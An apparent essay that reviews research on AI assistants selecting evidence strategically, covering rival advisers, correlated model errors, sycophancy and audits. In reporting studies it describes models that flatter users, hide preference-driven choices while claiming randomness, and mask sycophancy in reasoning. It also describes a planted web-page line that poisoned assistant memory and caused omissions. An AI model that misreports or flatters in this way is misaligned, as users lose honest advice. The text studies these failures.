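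Suppose the laboratory scores again run from 1 to 5, and a naive shopper assumes a 3 whenever nobody shows her a certificate. Two assistants hold the lamp's certificate. One works for the lamp's maker and wants her estimate high, and the other works for a competitor and wants it low. The first shows her the certificate if the lamp scores 4 or 5, and the second shows it if the lamp scores 1 or 2. If it scores 3, neither gains by showing it, but her guess is already right. Her estimate is therefore correct at every score, even if she never suspects either assistant of withholding evidence.

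Rivalry fails when nobody gains from revealing a fact. Suppose both makers use a battery that can overheat. Neither assistant will bring it up, and a shopper who has never heard of the problem won't ask.

Competition can reduce what people learn. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half of patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more than 50% likely to work well. Each company can let patients find out whether its own drug suits them, or reveal nothing. If neither reveals anything, each sells to 25% of patients. If both let patients find out, each sells to 34%. But a company that reveals alone sells to only 20%, because most of the patients who always buy learn that its drug won't suit them and switch to the rival. So both reveal nothing, although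 they would reveal everything if they colluded. Full disclosure becomes possible if each company can also let patients find out whether the other's drug suits them. An assistant that has access only to its own shop's reviews is therefore a poor check on its competitors.

When the user can't verify advice at all, the direction of the experts' biases matters most. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, prove that a user who consults two experts in turn never gains from the second if both lean the same way, and always gains if they lean in opposite ways. Thordal-Le Quement, in *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, adds that at least one of the opposed experts must not be an extremist. The user still won't learn everything if each expert speaks only once, but she may if they can rebut each other. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) supports a similar design, in which the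 user consults opposed parties one after the other in public, for sources that can lie but suffer some loss by doing so.

Asking more advisers can also make each one less informative. In Thordal-Le Quement's model, every expert knows the truth. Some share the user's aims and the rest want her estimate to be as high as possible, but she can't tell them apart. Suppose lamps are equally likely to score 1, 2 or 3, and nine assistants in ten are honest. If she can ask only one, the honest ones tell her the score and the others always say 3. If she can ask again whenever she hears a 3, a dishonest assistant describing a bad lamp does better to say 2, which sounds honest and ends her search. She could then no longer trust a report of 2, so honest assistants can tell her only whether the lamp scores above 1. Thordal-Le Quement's formulas give her an average squared error of 0.14 with one assistant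 and 0.17 with two.

A user can also be worse off when second opinions get cheaper or more experts are honest. With two assistants, her error jumps from 0.29 to 0.33 as the honest share passes one half, because dishonest assistants then have more to fear from a second opinion. Her error falls again as the share rises further. Chatbots make second opinions almost free, so a user can't credibly promise not to ask for one. The result applies less directly to strategic selection, because an assistant limited to true facts can't say a bad lamp is average. But it can mention one mild complaint to sound balanced.

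Naive buyers may get no protection from competition or from other buyers' scepticism. *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers* (Ispano and Schwardmann, 2016) models competing firms and some consumers who infer too little from a firm's silence about quality. Firms can exploit these consumers even when many others are sophisticated, and campaigns to educate consumers may encourage this exploitation. Mandatory disclosure restores efficiency in the model but shifts some of the gains from consumers to firms.

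### Whether a second AI is a rival

Another chatbot is the easiest second opinion to get, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first chatbot or selects evidence in a different direction.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 questions from the prediction site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. By that definition, two people who sensibly gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors.

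Questions with a known answer give a cleaner test. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when different companies built them.

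Switching to another company's model does not guarantee independence. In the experiments in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different model family was no more independent than one from the same family. The gain from replacing the original judge was largest (10.0 points) where the new system's errors were least like the judge's, and smallest (3.0 points) where they were most alike. That comparison covers only six set-ups.

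Sycophancy is a further problem, because sycophantic assistants lean towards whatever the user has told them. If the shopper tells two assistants that she likes the lamp, she has consulted two experts with the same bias. She could get them to argue opposite sides by telling one that she is about to buy the lamp and the other that she is about to return it. But she would have to suspect sycophancy already to try this, and it won't uncover a fact that both assistants miss.

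She should also avoid pasting the first assistant's answer into the second. According to *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026), one-sided arguments can steer models towards the side being argued for on contested yes-or-no questions.

### Showing how the assistant chose

An assistant could disclose its selection rule: what it searched for, how many relevant items it found and what it left out. Suppose it has ten test reports on two brands of headlamp, as in the earlier example, and shows the shopper one that favours its brand. Even if she knows the other nine exist, her best estimate of the probability that the brand is better is 50.1%. If the assistant adds that only four of the ten were favourable, she can work out the right figure, 31%, without reading the rest.

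Medicine has a similar remedy in trial registration. Researchers register a clinical trial before they know the results and state which outcomes they will measure. Readers can then compare the published paper with the register and notice if an outcome is missing, although registration doesn't supply the missing result.

An assistant's account of its own search is weaker than trial registration. It usually comes after the assistant has seen the evidence, so the assistant can define the pool to suit its conclusion. A search for "best headlamp reviews" might return ten reports, nine of them favourable, and an accurate count of those ten would still mislead. The relevant evidence about a headlamp also has no clear boundary, unlike a trial's short list of planned outcomes. Finally, the assistant would be reporting on itself, whereas outsiders keep the trial register.

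Language models are unreliable at this kind of report. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined choices that models' own preferences had influenced, and found that the answers shown to users almost never disclosed that influence. In some cases the model deliberately chose an option in its reasoning, then suggested in its answer that the choice had been random. A log of searches and results would be more trustworthy if the surrounding software recorded it and an outsider could inspect it.

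In the study of everyday decisions with hidden risks, Cahyono tested two remedies for omissions. The assistants' memory described the user as anxious and fond of short answers, and the user asked them to keep it simple. The first remedy told the assistants to include everything that could change the decision and to say so if details were missing. In the second, without seeing the user's profile, the model first listed the points she must know, and then it wrote a simple answer that included them. The table shows how many answers missed at least one critical fact.

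| Model | Neutral memory | No remedy | Instruction | List first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

With the instruction, only 2% to 8% of answers left out facts without saying so, but most of the missing facts were still not included. A user who reads "I've left out some details" still doesn't know what those details are, much like a user who reads a bias warning. Listing the facts first restored more of them in four of the five models. Like trial registration, this step sets what must be included, and does so before the writer has a reason to prefer one version.

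These assistants were shortening their answers rather than selling something. A company that wanted to hide a fact could keep it off the list. Language models wrote and checked the scenarios, and one non-expert reviewed them. When another model played the user, the omissions mostly didn't make its plans worse, perhaps because it already had the missing information. The effect of the omissions on human decisions is still unknown.

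### Checking by users

In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) imagine two people asking an assistant about intermittent fasting. The assistant tells the hopeful one that studies have found clear benefits for weight management, and the sceptical one that studies find no clear advantage over ordinary dieting. Both replies could be true. Cheng and Reshidi show that the way users check answers can produce this behaviour without training that rewards agreement, the usual explanation for it.

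In this model, a company advertises how reliable its AI is, but the AI may be less reliable on the user's topic. The user judges its reliability on that topic from its answer and from any check she makes, which reveals the correct answer. The company sets the AI's reporting policy in advance to make it look as reliable as advertised. Suppose the user expects a tax refund of $1,000 and the AI's best estimate is $1,200. A more reliable AI would give its own evidence more weight, so its estimates would tend to be further from what she expected. To look more reliable, the less reliable AI exaggerates the difference and might report $1,360.

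If she checks all answers equally often, exaggeration becomes riskier but still benefits the company, however often she checks. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the company does best by making at least some answers sycophantic. A less reliable AI's estimates tend to miss by more even when they are honest, so every check hurts its reputation, and answers close to her own view attract fewer checks. The table uses Cheng and Reshidi's example, in which an answer should put 97% of the weight on the AI's evidence if the AI is as reliable as advertised, but only 30% at its actual reliability.

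| How often the user checks | The company's best policy | Answer when the honest estimate is $1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Exaggerate every difference from her view by 80% | $1,360 |
| A quarter of all answers | Exaggerate by 19% | $1,238 |
| Every answer | Exaggerate by 6% | $1,212 |
| Rarely near her view, up to a quarter further away | Pull about 85% of estimates towards her view and exaggerate the rest | Depends on how far $200 is from her view by the model's scale |

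Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes honest reporting the best policy. The proof assumes that the company cares only about looking as reliable as advertised, and that the user knows the company's policy and doesn't change her checking habits in response. The theory has not been tested directly. It predicts that sycophancy varies between topics, and Cheng and Reshidi cite evidence that models give in to users more on international law than on elementary mathematics, but other explanations could also account for that difference.

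Checking every answer cuts the exaggeration in the model from 80% to 6%, so checking is still worthwhile there. The practical lesson is to check agreeable answers as often as surprising ones, perhaps by choosing at random. But this result assumes that checking reveals the truth. If the headlamp shopper only follows the links to the three reviews the assistant quoted, she will find that the quotations are accurate. She has to open the full list of reviews to find the failures.

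### Training against sycophancy

Developers could instead train assistants not to favour the user's view. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured three places where this tendency could enter. They counted agreement as a fault only if the user's claim needed correction or qualification, and their scale included leaving out relevant concerns.

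Human ratings were a weaker cause of agreeable replies than the usual account suggests. People preferred the more agreeable of two replies by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in three datasets, and the agreement was often appropriate. The differences between datasets matter for training. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on replies. In Community Alignment, raters from five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims.

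In one small model, grading instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness led to about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that suppressed those values. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. Better training data therefore solves only part of the problem, because information about the user can still bias an assistant's answers during a conversation.

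Training can also overcorrect. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it less agreeable. This also reduced its agreement with correct statements, by 30% when questions were worded neutrally but only 3% with the casual wording that had produced the sycophancy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises the related concern that a model trained to resist users may also fail to change its answer when they give it good evidence.

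A model that agrees with users less may still select evidence that favors their views. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that having models reason before answering reduces sycophancy but can also mask it. In some cases, the reasoning listed only the advantages of the chosen option and ignored those of the alternative. A test that scores only the final verdict would miss this. A developer who trained against that test could end up with an assistant that no longer openly agrees with users but still picks the facts that suit them.

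### A duty to present opposing evidence

A rule could require assistants to include the main evidence against whatever they recommend. This would help even users who ignore warnings, but someone has to decide what counts as main. An assistant recommending a headlamp could mention that one owner found the strap too tight and leave out the twelve whose lamps failed. A rule requiring equal space for both sides would make a vaccine's rare side effects look as important as the disease.

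A better standard is to require disclosure of any fact whose omission would change the decision. Cahyono cites work by Kim and colleagues that defines a fact as critical if removing it from the text changes the decision of a model reading it. By that standard, the source would have to disclose the failed lamps but not the strap. What it must disclose would still depend on the reader, since a fact that changes one shopper's decision may be irrelevant to another.

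Users' complaints would be a poor way to enforce such a duty. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) collected people's reasons for disliking AI answers on political questions. People who disliked an answer cited one-sidedness in 60% of cases when it argued for one side and in 45% when it was meant to be balanced.

### Audits that vary what the user says

One answer rarely shows why a fact is missing, so an auditor can ask the same question many times, changing only the user's stated beliefs, and compare the answers.

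In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reverse their verdicts to match a user's preference. They asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad, and kept those on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. In new conversations, the user said she preferred the opposite. Across 290,460 responses, the share in which a model reversed its verdict ranged from 5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 56% for the small Mistral-7B. Reversals were most common on education, at 39%, and least common on the environment, at 7%.

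Some of these reversals may be reasonable, because a person's tastes can affect whether a choice is good for her. The comparison still reveals far more than a single answer. Jiang and colleagues trained classifiers to spot reversals from the response alone, and the best one ranked a sycophantic response above an honest one only about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A user who sees one answer is unlikely to do much better.

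Jiang and colleagues measured changes of verdict but not omissions. Cahyono measured omissions but varied what the assistant remembered about the user's preferred style, not her opinion. Conlon and Schwardmann counted supporting arguments, which comes closer to an audit of strategic selection. Such an audit would combine these methods. The auditor would list the critical facts for each question, ask the question as users who lean each way, and record which facts the assistant leaves out. Suppose it leaves out the headlamp failures in 60% of answers to keen shoppers and 10% of answers to doubtful ones. Brevity alone wouldn't explain that 50-point gap. To test for commercial bias, the auditor could change which manufacturer pays the commission, much as Salvi and colleagues assigned sponsors at random.

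Such an audit depends on recognising what is missing. In *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), large models often failed to identify news previews that misled by subtle omission. Models that reasoned first caught more of them but raised more false alarms. A fixed list of facts makes the task easier. Using such a list, Cahyono's two AI judges agreed 82% of the time on whether a fact was present. But if AI systems also write the list, they may overlook the same risks as the assistant they are testing, so subject experts would have to check it.

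A company could also behave better when it recognises an audit, or change its instructions afterwards. Auditors would need to run repeated tests from ordinary-looking accounts, including accounts with a history. In Cahyono's study, two models summarised a web page containing one planted line, and every time they recorded that the user wanted short answers without warnings. Later, 93% of one model's answers and 84% of the other's missed a critical fact, compared with 21% and 7% after the same page without the line. An audit that used only fresh accounts would have found some omissions but missed this increase. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved the line, so developers can prevent this.
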